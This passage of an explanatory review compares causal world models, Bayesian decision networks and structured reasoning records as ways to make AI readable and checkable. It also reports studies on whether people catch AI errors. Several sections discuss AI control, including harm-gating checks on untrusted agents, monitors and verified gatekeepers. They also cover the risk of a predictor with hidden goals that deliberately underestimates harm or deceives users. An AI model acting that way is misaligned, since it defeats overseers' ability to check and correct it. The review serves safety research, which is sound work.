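*When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2027) shows why such a model can fail. If a hidden factor influenced both the past actions and their outcomes, the model's predictions treat the factor's effect as an effect of the action. A sequence model trained on the hospital's records without stone sizes would predict better results from B, and more records would only make that prediction more confident.

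In a simulation, Song and Cai strengthened a hidden factor step by step. The sequence model's average squared error rose from 0.043 to 16.3, while the error of a model with the true causal graph stayed at 0.040. The simulation shows the problem clearly, but Song and Cai built it to contain that problem.

They also tested agents on household tasks in a text-based game and on customer service for a shop and an airline. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

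| What the agent had | Household | Shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 41.8 | 38.1 | 18.2 |
| Sequence model | 37.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| True causal graph | 42.5 | 52.4 | 23.8 |
| Discovered graph with action checks | 49.6 | 54.9 | 39.1 |

The true graph helped with the shop but made almost no difference to the household tasks, where it added only one success in 134. For the airline, it did worse than the sequence model. CausalCompose, in the last row, did best everywhere, although it had to discover its graph. It also checks whether an action's prerequisites hold, predicts the effects, and compares the prediction with what happens. Those checks may account for much of its advantage.

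How information was presented to the agent mattered as much as the accuracy of the graph. In one experiment, reminding the agent of its current goal, without changing the graphs, raised success from 45% to 75% with the true graph and from 45% to 60% with a discovered one. On another set of tool-use tasks, success was 3.6% with a sequence model, 4.6% with a discovered graph and 5.7% with the true graph. This is the expected order, but all the agents nearly always failed.

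Some of these differences may be due to chance. The first three shop scores exactly match 8, 7 and 11 successes out of 21, so they may come from only 21 tasks. Song and Cai advise readers to treat most of the agent results as diagnostic comparisons rather than precise rankings.

The way CausalCompose discovers arrows also deserves scrutiny. It treats the agent's own past actions as interventions and looks for changes that follow them. But an agent chooses its actions for reasons, and those reasons may be connected to the outcome, which is the problem the graph was meant to solve. The formal rule also keeps an arrow after a single successful match. Song and Cai prove that

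P(at least one true arrow is missing) ≤ E × exp(−Nqr),

where E is the number of true arrows, N is the smallest number of trials for any of them, q is the lowest chance that a trial includes the right action, and r is the lowest chance of detecting its effect. With 10 arrows, 40 trials and qr = 0.2, the bound is about 0.3%. The formula says nothing about false arrows, though, and a rule that accepts one match will tend to collect more of them as trials accumulate.

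A person could inspect the discovered graph and delete a false arrow, which is not possible with a sequence model inside a neural network. The experiments measured only whether agents completed their tasks, so they don't show whether anyone would notice a false arrow.

### Letting a Bayesian network make the decision

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) proposes an architecture called Glassbox for decisions such as who qualifies for a public benefit. Its core is a Bayesian network, a graph in which each variable has a table giving the probability of its values for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. Experts and legal authorities specify this network in advance.

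The language model suggests values for the variables based on an applicant's file, and the network uses them to calculate the probability that the applicant qualifies. In Leonelli's hypothetical case, the model's output lists the applicant as unemployed but also includes weak signs of regular income. The network flags this combination as unlikely, so the system prompts the model to recheck the bank statements. The model's new output shows no income, and the network calculates a 0.87 probability that the applicant is eligible. The applicant can see every variable and challenge a specific one, such as their record of contributions.

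Leonelli wants the network to treat the language model's reading of a file as evidence of limited strength. Suppose the network starts with a 20% probability that an applicant has an income, and the file's wording is four times as likely if they do as if they don't. The odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, so the probability becomes 50% instead of 100%. This would stop one misreading from deciding the case, but there is no established way to turn a language model's confidence into a number like "four times".

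The network does the calculation, so its record passes the faithfulness check up to the point where a language model puts the result into words. The source check is harder to pass, since the model may misread the file. Asking the model to look again catches only readings that conflict with each other, and could also lead it to "correct" an unusual but true fact, such as an unemployed applicant receiving rent from a lodger.

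Leonelli warns that a badly specified graph would produce coherent but incorrect traces, and that officials may trust them more than a plain chatbot's answer because they look orderly. He leaves open who should specify the graph and how applicants could contest it. Nobody has built the system yet, so there are no error rates to compare with those of other methods.

A Bayesian network isn't automatically a causal model. Size → treatment and treatment → size can describe the same probabilities, and the direction matters only for predicting what an intervention would do. In the benefits example, most arrows represent legal criteria rather than causes. The system can therefore decide whether someone qualifies, but it would need further causal assumptions to predict how changing the benefit would affect their employment.

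### A graph of the network's own computation

All the graphs so far describe the world outside the AI model. Researchers also draw causal graphs of what happens inside a neural network, to show how it reaches an answer. Such a graph might accurately show that a model recommends treatment B because it compares the overall recovery rates, even though the recommendation is wrong. A model can also print a correct graph of the kidney-stone case without using it to produce its answer.

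Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, drew graphs of the second kind for GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019. They broke the activity of one layer into 256 features, selected the 64 most active, and fitted a linear model in which some features predict others. The graphs had 226 to 260 arrows.

Meherab and colleagues tested the graphs by setting one feature to zero and measuring the change in the features its arrows point to. Features with many outgoing arrows had 5.7 times as much effect as random ones, on a score that capped each ratio at 10. But they calculated these effects in their fitted linear model, not in GPT-2. The comparison was also uneven, because many of the random features had no outgoing arrows and so had no effect by construction. The score shows that some features are influential in the graph, but not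 that GPT-2 computes the way the graph describes.

The arrows come from correlations between features, so their direction is uncertain, as it is for arrows drawn from hospital records. But experiments on GPT-2 are easy to run and harm nobody. A researcher can change a feature inside the model, let it finish its computation, and see whether the later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

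## Explicit world models in proposals for safe AI

Song and Cai judged their agents by how many tasks they completed. Safety researchers instead want a world model that lets a person or program check what a system predicts an action will cause before it acts, and stop it if the prediction includes serious harm. A chain of thought sometimes includes such predictions, but it isn't required to.

Two systems with the same beliefs but different goals can choose opposite actions, so a system's forecast isn't enough to predict what it will do. Some proposals therefore attach a stopping rule to the forecast, and some also try to build a predictor that has no goals.

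### How Scientist AI would work

Scientist AI is a proposal from LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Today's language models learn to imitate people, who have goals, and then receive rewards for answers that users approve of. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) argues that either stage could give a model goals that nobody chose. To avoid this, the core of Scientist AI would only estimate probabilities.

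*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) builds its design from statements that are either true or false, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". Each statement names a variable that is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. "Yoshua uttered Hello!" is also such a statement, although "Hello!" by itself is neither true nor false.

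Before training, a program would convert all the training text into such statements. Most sentences become records that somebody claimed something, with the source and date. Only direct measurements, the output of programs that have run, and proven statements count as plain facts. Fact F2 from the Advil example would probably become:

> The FDA's *Ibuprofen Drug Facts Label* stated: ibuprofen is an NSAID.

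This record is true even if the label is wrong. "Ibuprofen is an NSAID" is a separate variable that the system hasn't observed. An ordinary knowledge base stores the fact and perhaps notes its source, but this system treats the claim as data from which to infer whether ibuprofen is an NSAID.

A neural network called the Predictor does the inferring. Given a context x and a statement y, it outputs Q(y | x), which training pushes towards

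P(y | x, D),

where D is the full set of records. This target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from starting with broad assumptions and updating on every record by Bayes' rule. Suppose the starting probability that NSAIDs raise bleeding risk with warfarin is 50%, and that medical reviews make this claim 80% of the time if it is true and 20% if it is false. One review raises the probability to 80%, and a second, independent review raises it to 94%. A blog post that copies the first review should add nothing. Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for billions of records, so the Predictor only approximates it.

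A second trained model, the Explainer, proposes other statements that bear on a question. For "Advil is safe with warfarin without a doctor's approval", it might propose "ibuprofen is an NSAID" and "NSAIDs raise bleeding risk with warfarin". Suppose the Predictor gives the first a probability of 0.98, and the second 0.95 if the first is true. Both are then true with probability 0.931. If the Predictor gives "safe" a probability of 0.03 when both are true and 0.60 otherwise, the answer is

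0.931 × 0.03 + 0.069 × 0.60 ≈ 0.07.

The real system would approximate this sum by sampling. It could return the 7% with the proposed statements as a trace, and a pharmacist could then dispute one of them.

The trace passes the faithfulness check for the final sum, because changing any of the four probabilities changes the answer. But the probabilities come from a neural network. If the user asks the system to explain one of them, it produces more statements, with probabilities from the same network. The Predictor can also answer without the Explainer, and then there is no trace. Unlike Cyc, Scientist AI has no store of beliefs that people could read, so they would have to query it to learn its beliefs.

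### Checking an answer before releasing it

Ordinary code, which people can inspect, would decide whether an answer leaves the system. For a harm H that the designers specify, it asks the Predictor how likely H is if the system releases the answer and if it stays silent. It then computes

increase = logit Q(H | do(release)) − logit Q(H | do(stay silent)),

where logit(p) is the log-odds of p. If the probability of harm is 2% with the answer and 1% without it, the increase is 0.70. With a limit of 0.5, the code would withhold the answer. The same check could screen the actions of another AI agent that nobody trusts, which is how LawZero hopes to use it first.

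The limit applies to each answer separately. Ten answers that each add 0.4 would all pass, but if their effects added up, they would raise a 1% risk to 36%. Bengio and colleagues recognize this problem and treat safety over a whole series of answers as a further condition that developers must check or assume.

### Who decides what counts as a fact?

The reliability of the trace depends first on how the program records text. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for this program but no algorithm. That gap matters even for one of their own examples, "The Earth orbits the Sun", which they list as a plain fact. The statement is a very well supported conclusion from many measurements, not a single measurement, a program's output or a mathematical proof. They also let designers give factual status to some scientific statements. Somebody would have to decide which statements qualify, and a wrong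 entry could do lasting damage because the system treats recorded facts as certain.

The main safeguard is to record a sentence by default as a claim someone made, not as a fact. This loses little information when the sentence is true, because the Predictor can still infer its truth from other evidence. It also limits the harm from false text that an attacker plants online, but not from an attack on the conversion program.

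Conversion can also lose words such as "not" or "unless", as triple extraction can. Keeping the full sentence in the record would avoid this, so conversion should be easier than translating the sentence into logic.

In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) acknowledges that recording most text as claims leaves few plain facts in the Predictor's training data, although users will ask about plain facts. The design compensates by requiring the Explainer to include "x is true" among the possible explanations whenever a record reports that someone claimed x, so the Predictor has to estimate the probability that x is true.

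Bengio and colleagues assume that facts will usually be good explanations, because people's beliefs generally come from how the world is. That is reasonable for weather reports but less so for myths. Their example of a myth is the flat Earth, which a huge amount of other data contradicts. But if fifty leaflets copied a warning about a rare drug interaction from one mistaken letter, there might be no contrary data, and the Predictor would have to work out that the leaflets weren't independent.

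### Does a statement mean the same thing to the system?

In 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Xu described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to get a model to report information it has learned when people can't check the answer themselves.

Suppose a hospital trains a system on the statement "the patient is bleeding internally" and takes the correct answers from scans. The system could learn to estimate either whether the patient is bleeding or whether a scan would show bleeding. Both fit all the training answers, but they differ when a scan misses a bleed, and a reader can't tell from the statement's wording which one the system learned. A trace containing that statement could therefore mislead a doctor even though it is easy to read.

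Bengio and colleagues reply that a statement in their system has to fit much more than one set of labels. It must also agree with paraphrases, translations, related measurements, and the truth or falsity of statements it implies or contradicts. In the hospital example, later blood counts and operations would fit "is bleeding" better than "a scan would show bleeding". A hidden meaning should therefore make the data harder to explain, which training penalizes.

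This argument is good where such later evidence exists, but much weaker for things nobody observes directly, such as whether an AI agent intends to deceive its users. Those are exactly the things a safety check would need to cover. Bengio and colleagues accept that they have only partly solved ELK, since the network could hold beliefs that it never expresses as statements.

When an audience member asked Bengio which part of the programme might be hardest, he answered that the meaning of these variables might drift. He suggested testing whether the system interprets a statement as an ordinary language model would. This test would catch gross misreadings, but ordinary language models learned from what people write, so agreement with one can't show whether the system reports what is true or what people would believe.

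The 2026 paper proposes more useful tests, which check whether the Predictor distinguishes x from "someone claimed x", gives paraphrases the same probability, and treats contradictory statements as incompatible. Potash's results suggest that today's models would differ widely on tests like these. But the tests check only consistency, so a system that misread a statement in the same way everywhere would pass.

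Bengio also defends a weaker claim, that the system may withhold knowledge but won't lie when it expresses high confidence. To apply this to future harm, he replaces "harm will occur" with a statement such as "the probability of harm is between 0.90 and 0.95", which is definitely true or false given the data. The 2026 paper's proof that unjustified confidence becomes rare takes only a few lines because it assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior on nearly all the questions it will receive. Even if that assumption holds, the posterior can be wrong, so a Predictor trained on bad data could report a mistake with high confidence without lying.

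### Can a system learn causes without acting?

The Predictor learns from a fixed set of records and never experiments. Critics object that records alone often can't determine what causes what, as in the kidney stone example, where several graphs fit the same table. Bengio and colleagues require that, as the data grow, they reveal as much about the true causal model as all possible observations could, but they do not show that their data would meet this requirement.

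The objection is weaker when the records include experiments that other people ran. A system can learn from a published randomized trial without treating any patients. It can also use dates to rule out effects that precede their causes. If several graphs still fit, it should divide its probability among them. If it doesn't know when the kidney stones were measured, it should report that the better treatment is uncertain, which is honest but doesn't help the hospital choose.

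Somebody must then run an experiment. In this design, people or separate code would run it, and the results would be added to the records for a later round of training. New science therefore requires something that acts, but it doesn't have to be the Predictor. The component that chooses experiments would need its own safety argument, which the paper does not attempt. A developer who lets a model learn directly from its actions might also make faster progress than one who uses this design.

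Forecasting the effects of actions without precedent is harder. The paper requires every future event to follow a causal mechanism that already operated in the past. The laws of physics meet this condition. The first AI system able to run a large company might have effects that depend on combinations of mechanisms with no close parallel in the records, and those effects are the most important ones for a safety check to predict.

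### The argument against hidden goals

A readable trace would be little use if training produced a Predictor that deliberately underestimated harm. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is very unlikely, because training never rewards a Predictor for what happens after it answers. Group all possible Predictors by their training error. Let r be the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training, and let c be the most that training can multiply that share. Then

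P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ c × r.

The inequality follows by simple algebra once c exists, so the main question is whether c and r are small. The paper suggests that r is small through a hypothetical example in which a Predictor monitors a mental-health chatbot. The Predictor would have to misjudge 100 exchanges with each of 100 users to allow severe harm. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

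The paper rightly presents this number only as an illustration. A single misunderstanding of what "severe harm" means could cause all 10,000 errors together. Nobody can calculate c or r directly. Researchers could disprove a claim that r is small by finding many dangerous Predictors, but finding none would not confirm it.

LawZero accurately describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions. It also claims that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That claim is harder to accept for the complete system, which becomes safer by withholding answers, some of which will be accurate and useful.

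### Guaranteed Safe AI

In Scientist AI, a neural network estimates the harm. Guaranteed Safe AI, a framework that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024, requires a mathematical proof instead. The framework has three parts. The world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, the specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model.

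Take a controller that fills a 10-litre tank. The world model states that the pump adds at most 1 litre per step and that nothing else raises the level. The specification is that the tank never overflows. The controller starts at 5 litres and runs the pump only when the level is below 8. One way to prove that this is safe is to find a function B of the level s that meets three conditions:

- B(s) is at most 0 at the start.
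- B(s) is above 0 whenever the tank overflows.
- No step can take B(s) from 0 or below to above 0.

The function B(s) = s − 9 works. It is −4 at the start and above 1 in any overflow. When the level is below 8 litres, one step can't raise it past 9, and at 8 litres or more the pump is off. The tank therefore never overflows in this world model.

Such a function is called a certificate. Finding one for a real system can be extremely difficult, but checking one is much easier, so an untrusted AI can search for a certificate and a small, trusted program can check it. In *Safeguarded AI*, a research programme's thesis from May 2026, Ammann hopes to extend this approach to systems such as neural networks that control a power grid.

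Now suppose a worn valve lets 3 litres through at each step. At 7.9 litres the controller runs the pump, the level reaches 10.9, and the tank overflows. The proof contains no mistake and passes the step check, but it is about a tank with a sound valve, so its conclusion is only as reliable as the world model.

Ammann lists monitoring as a further defence. A monitor compares what happens with what the world model allows, and a backup controller can take over if the two don't match. If the valve failed at 5 litres, the monitor would detect a jump to 8 and could stop the pump, but after a failure at 7.9 litres, the first sign would be the overflow.

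The objection is more serious for some subjects than for others. Engineers can describe a computer chip and a programming language almost completely. Ammann points to seL4, the verified core of an operating system, which withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people aboard. No economy or ecosystem has been described as completely. For such subjects, the thesis suggests that verification may have to aim at consistency rather than correctness, though a consistent model of an economy can still be badly wrong.

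The specification is also a problem. Bengio and colleagues, who also need a definition of harm, concede that a definition that could withstand a powerful optimizer would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. A prover can't supply the specification, because people must decide which risks are acceptable.

### ARIA's change of course

ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, launched the Safeguarded AI programme to develop this approach. According to its original thesis, from 2024, the programme would show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees, which would help build political agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified gatekeeper.

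In November 2025 the programme stopped a competition to fund a team that would train specialized AI for the task. David Dalrymple, then its director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved faster than he expected. He thought many of the necessary abilities would soon be available anyway, and that the competition would more likely than not have selected no team. The agency said its conviction in the programme's vision was "unchanged".

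Ammann, who now directs the programme, gives that reason in the revised thesis and adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from training AI to building open-source tools and now begins with cybersecurity.

The first reason is about who should build an AI that can write proofs. Better AI models make certificates easier to find, but they don't help establish whether a world model matches the world. The second reason is a judgement about politics. Neither is evidence that the method failed, but it is too early to call it a success because the programme runs until the end of 2027.

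Dalrymple attributed the move to cybersecurity to the need for quick results and the faster feedback in information technology, but software is also where a world model is easiest to get right. The verified firewall he suggested as a demonstration would be valuable, but it would be weak evidence that anyone can verify an AI system's effects on society.

The planned tools resemble a knowledge base that applies a step check to each new entry. A program could require a proof with each new theorem, so that everything stored follows from the axioms. It would keep both successful and abandoned attempts, so a reviewer could trace the provenance of each result. These checks would not keep out a false axiom. Ammann writes that trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and the programme funds tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples. Such a tool might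 have exposed the mistranslated "unless" in rule R3.

### A world model with no agent attached

Ruthenis (2025), in *Research Agenda*, wants to produce a standalone world model, with no system acting on it. The model would be written in symbols, and people would study it as they study a large program or a physics textbook. They could use what they learned to make AI safe or to enhance human intelligence.

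The plan relies on compression. With 20 NSAIDs and 10 anticoagulants, a list of every risky pair has 200 entries. Listing each drug's class takes 30 entries, and adding rule R1 brings the total to 31. The shorter version also shows why the pairs are risky. Ruthenis expects that a powerful enough compression process, given varied data about the world, would find such structure at every level, from cells to economies.

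To keep the result readable, the process would measure length in a language that people know, such as Python. It could invent new concepts, but it would have to define them in that language first. A neural network written out this way would be very long, because each weight would need its own entry. Ruthenis therefore expects the shortest version to build unfamiliar concepts from familiar ones in small steps, each easy to follow.

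One objection is that any good model of the world must be too messy for people to understand. Ruthenis replies that people already have symbolic models they can understand, since they break complicated things into parts. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a person's model is readable at most to that person, and only partly. The physicians Clancey described, for example, followed rules correctly but couldn't explain them.

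The concepts could also be too unfamiliar for people to understand. Compression does not favor ideas that people find natural. If one formula described both drug interactions and shipping delays, and reusing it saved space, the model would include it even if it matched nothing a reader could name. Small steps would let a patient reader work out how the formula is defined, but not necessarily what it means. Ruthenis expects some needlessly cryptic code but thinks practical adjustments could fix it.

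The model's size is a separate difficulty, as with any large knowledge base. A reader with a narrow question could read just the definitions that the answer depends on. But this shortcut would not show that the model contains nothing dangerous, such as a detailed simulation of an AI that tries to manipulate anyone reading the model. Ruthenis suggests leaving agents out of the data and modelling only biology or physics, which would also make the model smaller. One commenter doubts that this is possible, because people chose which observations to record and so left traces of themselves throughout the data.

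Other commenters question whether anyone can build the model. One argues that there are endless facts to discover about something as trivial as wrinkles in shirts, so a system needs goals to decide what is worth learning. Ruthenis answers that people can make that choice by selecting the data. Another commenter, who has worked on program induction (finding programs that explain data), thinks the plan would require a revolution in that field and sees no clear reason to expect one. The agenda's own progress report supports some of this doubt. According to the report, the theory of learning abstractions is well developed, but the agenda has no formal account yet of how to recognize a familiar structure in a new form, and only preliminary ideas for sorting raw data into usable examples.

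### Making systems readable by design

Ruthenis's plan and Guaranteed Safe AI both favour inherently interpretable architectures, whose working parts are readable from the start, over training an ordinary network and explaining it afterwards. Such an explanation may be wrong, as with the graphs of GPT-2 that described a fitted model better than they described GPT-2. If the computer runs the readable structure itself, a checker can change a part and see the result change, as with an inference engine.

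The usual objection is that systems that learned directly in symbols have done much worse than neural networks. Ruthenis accepts this but attributes it to how those systems searched for a model. Small adjustments to a network's weights can improve it gradually, while a small change to a program often breaks it. He therefore wants a process that may use any method to find the model, as long as the final model is symbolic. This avoids the objection about past systems but leaves open whether a symbolic model could match a network in ability. If it were much weaker, developers would have a strong incentive to use the network instead, leaving the readable model unused.

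## Whether people find errors better in a structured record

A readable model is useful only if its readers notice the mistakes in it. Many of the methods in earlier sections rely at some point on a person to catch errors, such as a pharmacist who spots a mistranslated "unless" or a doctor who rejects an absurd causal chain. Programs clearly check formal steps more easily than free text, but the few experiments on whether people do too have had mixed results.

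### Planted errors in school mathematics

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 undergraduates each judge ten solutions to school word problems. One problem was to find the floor area of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. Each solution had four to seven steps, and nine of the ten contained a planted error, such as a wrong unit conversion or a missing step. Students who called a solution wrong also had to name the faulty step.

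Each student saw one of four formats:

- Plain text gave the steps in paragraphs.
- Interactive text showed the same steps one at a time, beside a summary of the problem's quantities. Each quantity had its own colour everywhere on the page.
- Interactive code turned each step into a line of simplified program code.
- The interactive graph drew quantities as nodes and joined them by the operations that connect them.

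The three interactive formats all had the summary and the colours. The results were as follows:

| Format | Right verdict (%) | Faulty step found (%) | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5 | 66.1 | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6 | 79.3 | 59.5 |
| Interactive code | 82.5 | 80.1 | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6 | 85.2 | 57.9 |

Every interactive format did significantly better than plain text on the first two measures. Interactive text, which has no nodes or arrows, beat plain text by 7.1 points on verdicts and 13.2 points on finding the faulty step, compared with 12.1 and 19.1 points for the graph. The three interactive formats' verdict scores didn't differ significantly from one another. Most of the gain therefore probably came from the summary, the colours and the step controls, which a developer could add to an ordinary chain of thought. But the summary is itself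 a small structured record, and we can't tell from the study how much it contributed.

The verdict scores are weak evidence, because a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than any of the four groups. Each student also saw only one correct solution, so the study shows little about how often each format leads people to reject sound reasoning. Zhou and colleagues included only one to keep the test short, since a balanced test covering all nine types of error would have needed 18 questions. The faulty-step scores are better evidence, because a random guess among four to seven steps would be right at most a quarter of the time.

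The differences in time are weak evidence. No format was significantly faster than another, and the paper prints the same test statistic for verdicts, faulty steps and time, which is probably a copying error. The students could also have solved these problems themselves and compared answers, which people checking an AI on unfamiliar material can't do.

### When a graph helps and when it gets in the way

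In *GRAPHIONALE*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment with 204 online participants. Each person answered 15 puzzles. After answering each puzzle, they read an argument for one of the options, written by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and could then change their answer. For five of the puzzles, the argument defended a wrong answer.

About half the participants had verbal puzzles, such as working out from a timetable when somebody could have gone to the park. The others had visual puzzles, where they had to find the missing panel in a grid of shapes. Some people saw the arguments as graphs, with premises leading to intermediate conclusions and then to the answer. Colours and line styles distinguished support from objections, and each node held a short phrase that expanded into a full sentence. Others read the same content as text with headings and bullet points.

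The researchers measured trust calibration, which is how well people's reliance on an AI matches whether it is right. They used four measures:

- Appropriate trust is the share of all questions on which people accepted a right AI answer or rejected a wrong one.
- Over-trust is the share of wrong AI answers that people followed.
- Under-trust is the share of right AI answers that people rejected.
- Error correction is the share of wrong AI answers that people replaced with the right one.

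The table gives the score with graphs minus the score with text, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Measure | Verbal puzzles | Hard verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate trust | about +3 | +5.7 | −16.5* |
| Over-trust | −14.4* | −19.9* | about +11 |
| Under-trust | about +3 | – | +18.6* |
| Error correction | +12.7* | +18.2* | −23.3* |

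(The figures marked "about" follow from the paper's estimates of how much the graph's effect differs between verbal and visual puzzles.)

Graphs helped people resist wrong arguments on verbal puzzles, but only when the puzzles were hard. The overall share of correct decisions barely changed, partly because two thirds of the arguments were for correct answers. With a model that is wrong less than a third of the time, the overall gain would probably be even smaller.

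Graphs hurt performance on visual puzzles at both levels of difficulty. Wang and colleagues argue that graphs suit problems solved by a chain of inferences, but that with a visual puzzle people have to keep the picture in mind while they read abstract labels. One sample label in the system's instructions, "color progression: 31 → 59 → 87", describes shades of grey with numbers that nobody could read off a picture. Participants asked for highlights on the images themselves.

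The type of error may matter too. When the team inspected a separate sample of GPT-5.4's arguments for wrong answers, faulty inferences stood out in the verbal puzzles and false premises in the visual ones. A graph displays inferences, so it should make a step check easier, but it doesn't show whether a premise matches the picture, which is a source check. This would explain why graphs helped only with verbal puzzles, but not why they made people worse at visual ones.

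The paper also suggests that graphs made flawed visual reasoning seem more credible than it should have. The evidence for this is weak, because over-trust did not rise significantly, and people clearly rejected more of the correct answers. They did spend less time on each visual puzzle with a graph (28.2 seconds against 36.7), so they may have read less carefully.

These results are a reason to be cautious about the mathematics experiment. Nine of the ten solutions there were wrong, so students' verdict scores would have risen even if the graph only made them more suspicious. Graphs also helped with easy problems in school mathematics but not in verbal puzzles, perhaps because the comparison texts differed. Wang's team organized theirs with headings and bullet points, while the mathematics students without graphs read plain paragraphs, so part of the gain in mathematics may have come from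 better layout.

### Preferences and performance

In *GRAPHIONALE*, the groups with worse results gave their format higher ratings. On a seven-point scale, people who had graphs for verbal puzzles were 0.76 points less satisfied than people who had text, and found the format harder to use. For visual puzzles, people with graphs were 0.74 points more satisfied and 0.99 points more engaged. Wang and colleagues describe this as people preferring the format that served them worse, but the ratings came from different groups, and no participant compared the two formats.

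Verbal graphs may have received low ratings partly because they succeeded in making the AI's errors more visible. People lost confidence when they saw the errors. One participant complained, "Once it gets one thing wrong it's hard to follow the logic."

Ratings and results can also agree, as they did for the mathematics students, who rated the graph highest for finding errors and did best with it. But a designer can't tell in advance whether they will agree, and so still needs to measure accuracy even when ratings are good.

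On verbal puzzles, graphs reduced over-trust by 19.5 points among people who said they enjoy effortful thinking, but made no reliable difference among other people. This comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that graphs mainly help people who are willing to work through them.

Readers who become more sceptical may still not act on their doubts. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) had 26 researchers edit text that a language model had written about scientific papers. One interface showed ordinary citations. The other split both the model's answers and the papers into claims and evidence, then marked claims that the papers didn't support and points that the answer had left out.

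The researchers trusted the model significantly less with the detailed interface, but the amount of text they changed didn't differ significantly. They liked the idea of the detailed breakdown but found it cluttered, and they were short of time. The study counted how many characters people changed, not whether they removed the errors, so a few well-chosen corrections would hardly register. Still, a record that lowers trust without leading to better corrections does little to improve the finished text.

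### Long reasoning with automatic flags

The graphs in these experiments were small, whereas a real chain of thought can have more than a hundred steps. In an early design study for *GRAPHIONALE*, people complained that large diagrams were tiring to navigate and that nodes containing whole sentences felt like reading the text again. One suggested limiting diagrams to three or four layers with three to five nodes each.

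In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) describe ReasonDiag, a system they built for these longer cases. They first surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models. Many found chains of thought too long and repetitive, and several couldn't connect premises to conclusions when a model revised an earlier step. Some checked facts by searching the web or comparing them with what they already knew.

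In ReasonDiag, a language model splits the reasoning into single statements and links each one to its premises. The system looks up factual claims on the web and uses a solver to test the logical steps. It then draws the statements as a graph, marks suspected errors in red, and shows which later statements depend on them. The user can open the evidence for each mark and decide whether the mark is right.

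Chen and colleagues tested the automatic part of ReasonDiag on 13 chains of thought with 1,171 checkable statements. On average, it found 80.1% of the errors, but only 30.6% of its flags were correct. GPT-5 with a simple prompt found 65.8% of the errors, and 43.2% of its flags were correct. At those rates, for every ten errors, ReasonDiag would find eight and raise about 18 false alarms, while GPT-5 would find six or seven and raise about nine.

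The team prefers more false alarms because a missed error may send the user back to the full text, while a false alarm requires only one more check. That is reasonable if users check each flag, but they might start ignoring the red marks, or assume that everything unmarked is correct even though a fifth of the errors have no mark. The structure reduces the work somewhat. About 44% of the false alarms arose when the system wrongly flagged an early statement and then flagged later ones that depended on it, so a user can clear many of them by checking the earliest.

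In one case, a model had to find how many at-bats a New York Yankees player had in 1977. It first recalled some statistics with the remark "but I'm not sure", then repeated them as fact in later steps. A user followed the links back from the answer and found that the model had never confirmed the numbers. In plain text, dozens of sentences may separate the first doubtful mention from the confident one.

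Sixteen users tried ReasonDiag and gave it an average of 6.25 out of 7 for helping them locate faulty steps. The paper concludes that it works better than reading plain text, but no group used plain text, and the team didn't report how many errors the users found. Given the *GRAPHIONALE* results, high ratings alone only weakly support that conclusion. Users also struggled with dense diagrams. One said that with many crossing lines, "it becomes impossible to tell which node connects to which".

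### Experts and large knowledge graphs

None of these experiments used a large knowledge base, where the reader sees only the few entries that a query returns. Li, Appleby and colleagues (2025) come closer in *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems*. They observed 14 practitioners, all with experience of both knowledge graphs and language models, as they worked with Wikidata and a graph of cybersecurity data. Their system, LinkQ, uses a language model to turn a question into a formal query, which a program then runs. The screen shows the query's path through the graph and a description of each entity and relation in the query.

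The team deliberately included questions that the language model usually got wrong. Even the knowledge-graph experts tended to trust the results too much. Some accepted a wrong answer because the query's path matched how they would have searched. Others imagined circumstances in which a blatantly wrong result could be true. People with more experience studied the query more closely, but this didn't reliably stop them from trusting wrong answers. Every participant had the diagrams, so the study can't show whether people would have made fewer mistakes with text.

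Practitioners often want such diagrams for the wrong reason. In the interviews behind *A Preliminary Roadmap for LLMs as Assistants* (2024), eleven people asked for visualizations on demand, most commonly "to increase trust in the LLM". LinkQ's diagrams seem to have increased trust even when the answer was wrong. It would help a checker more if each answer showed which information came from the knowledge graph and which from the model's own knowledge, as one participant requested.

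None of these studies tested whether people notice when a record fails the faithfulness check. The graphs in *GRAPHIONALE* would have failed it, because GPT-5.4 received each answer, right or wrong, before writing an argument for it. The survey afterwards still included a question about whether participants understood the AI's internal reasoning process.

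## Structured records compared with free-text reasoning

People can rarely tell from reading a record whether the system used it to produce the answer. Comparing structured records with free text therefore requires looking at how each system arrives at its answers, and at the disadvantages of adding structure.

### The case for free text

Ordinary language can express almost anything, including phrases such as "most people" that are hard to put into first-order logic. Free text also needs no schema (a fixed list of the fields or relations that a record may contain), so a model can mention a patient's ulcer even if the developers made no field for ulcers. Language models are also trained on far more ordinary text than formal logic.

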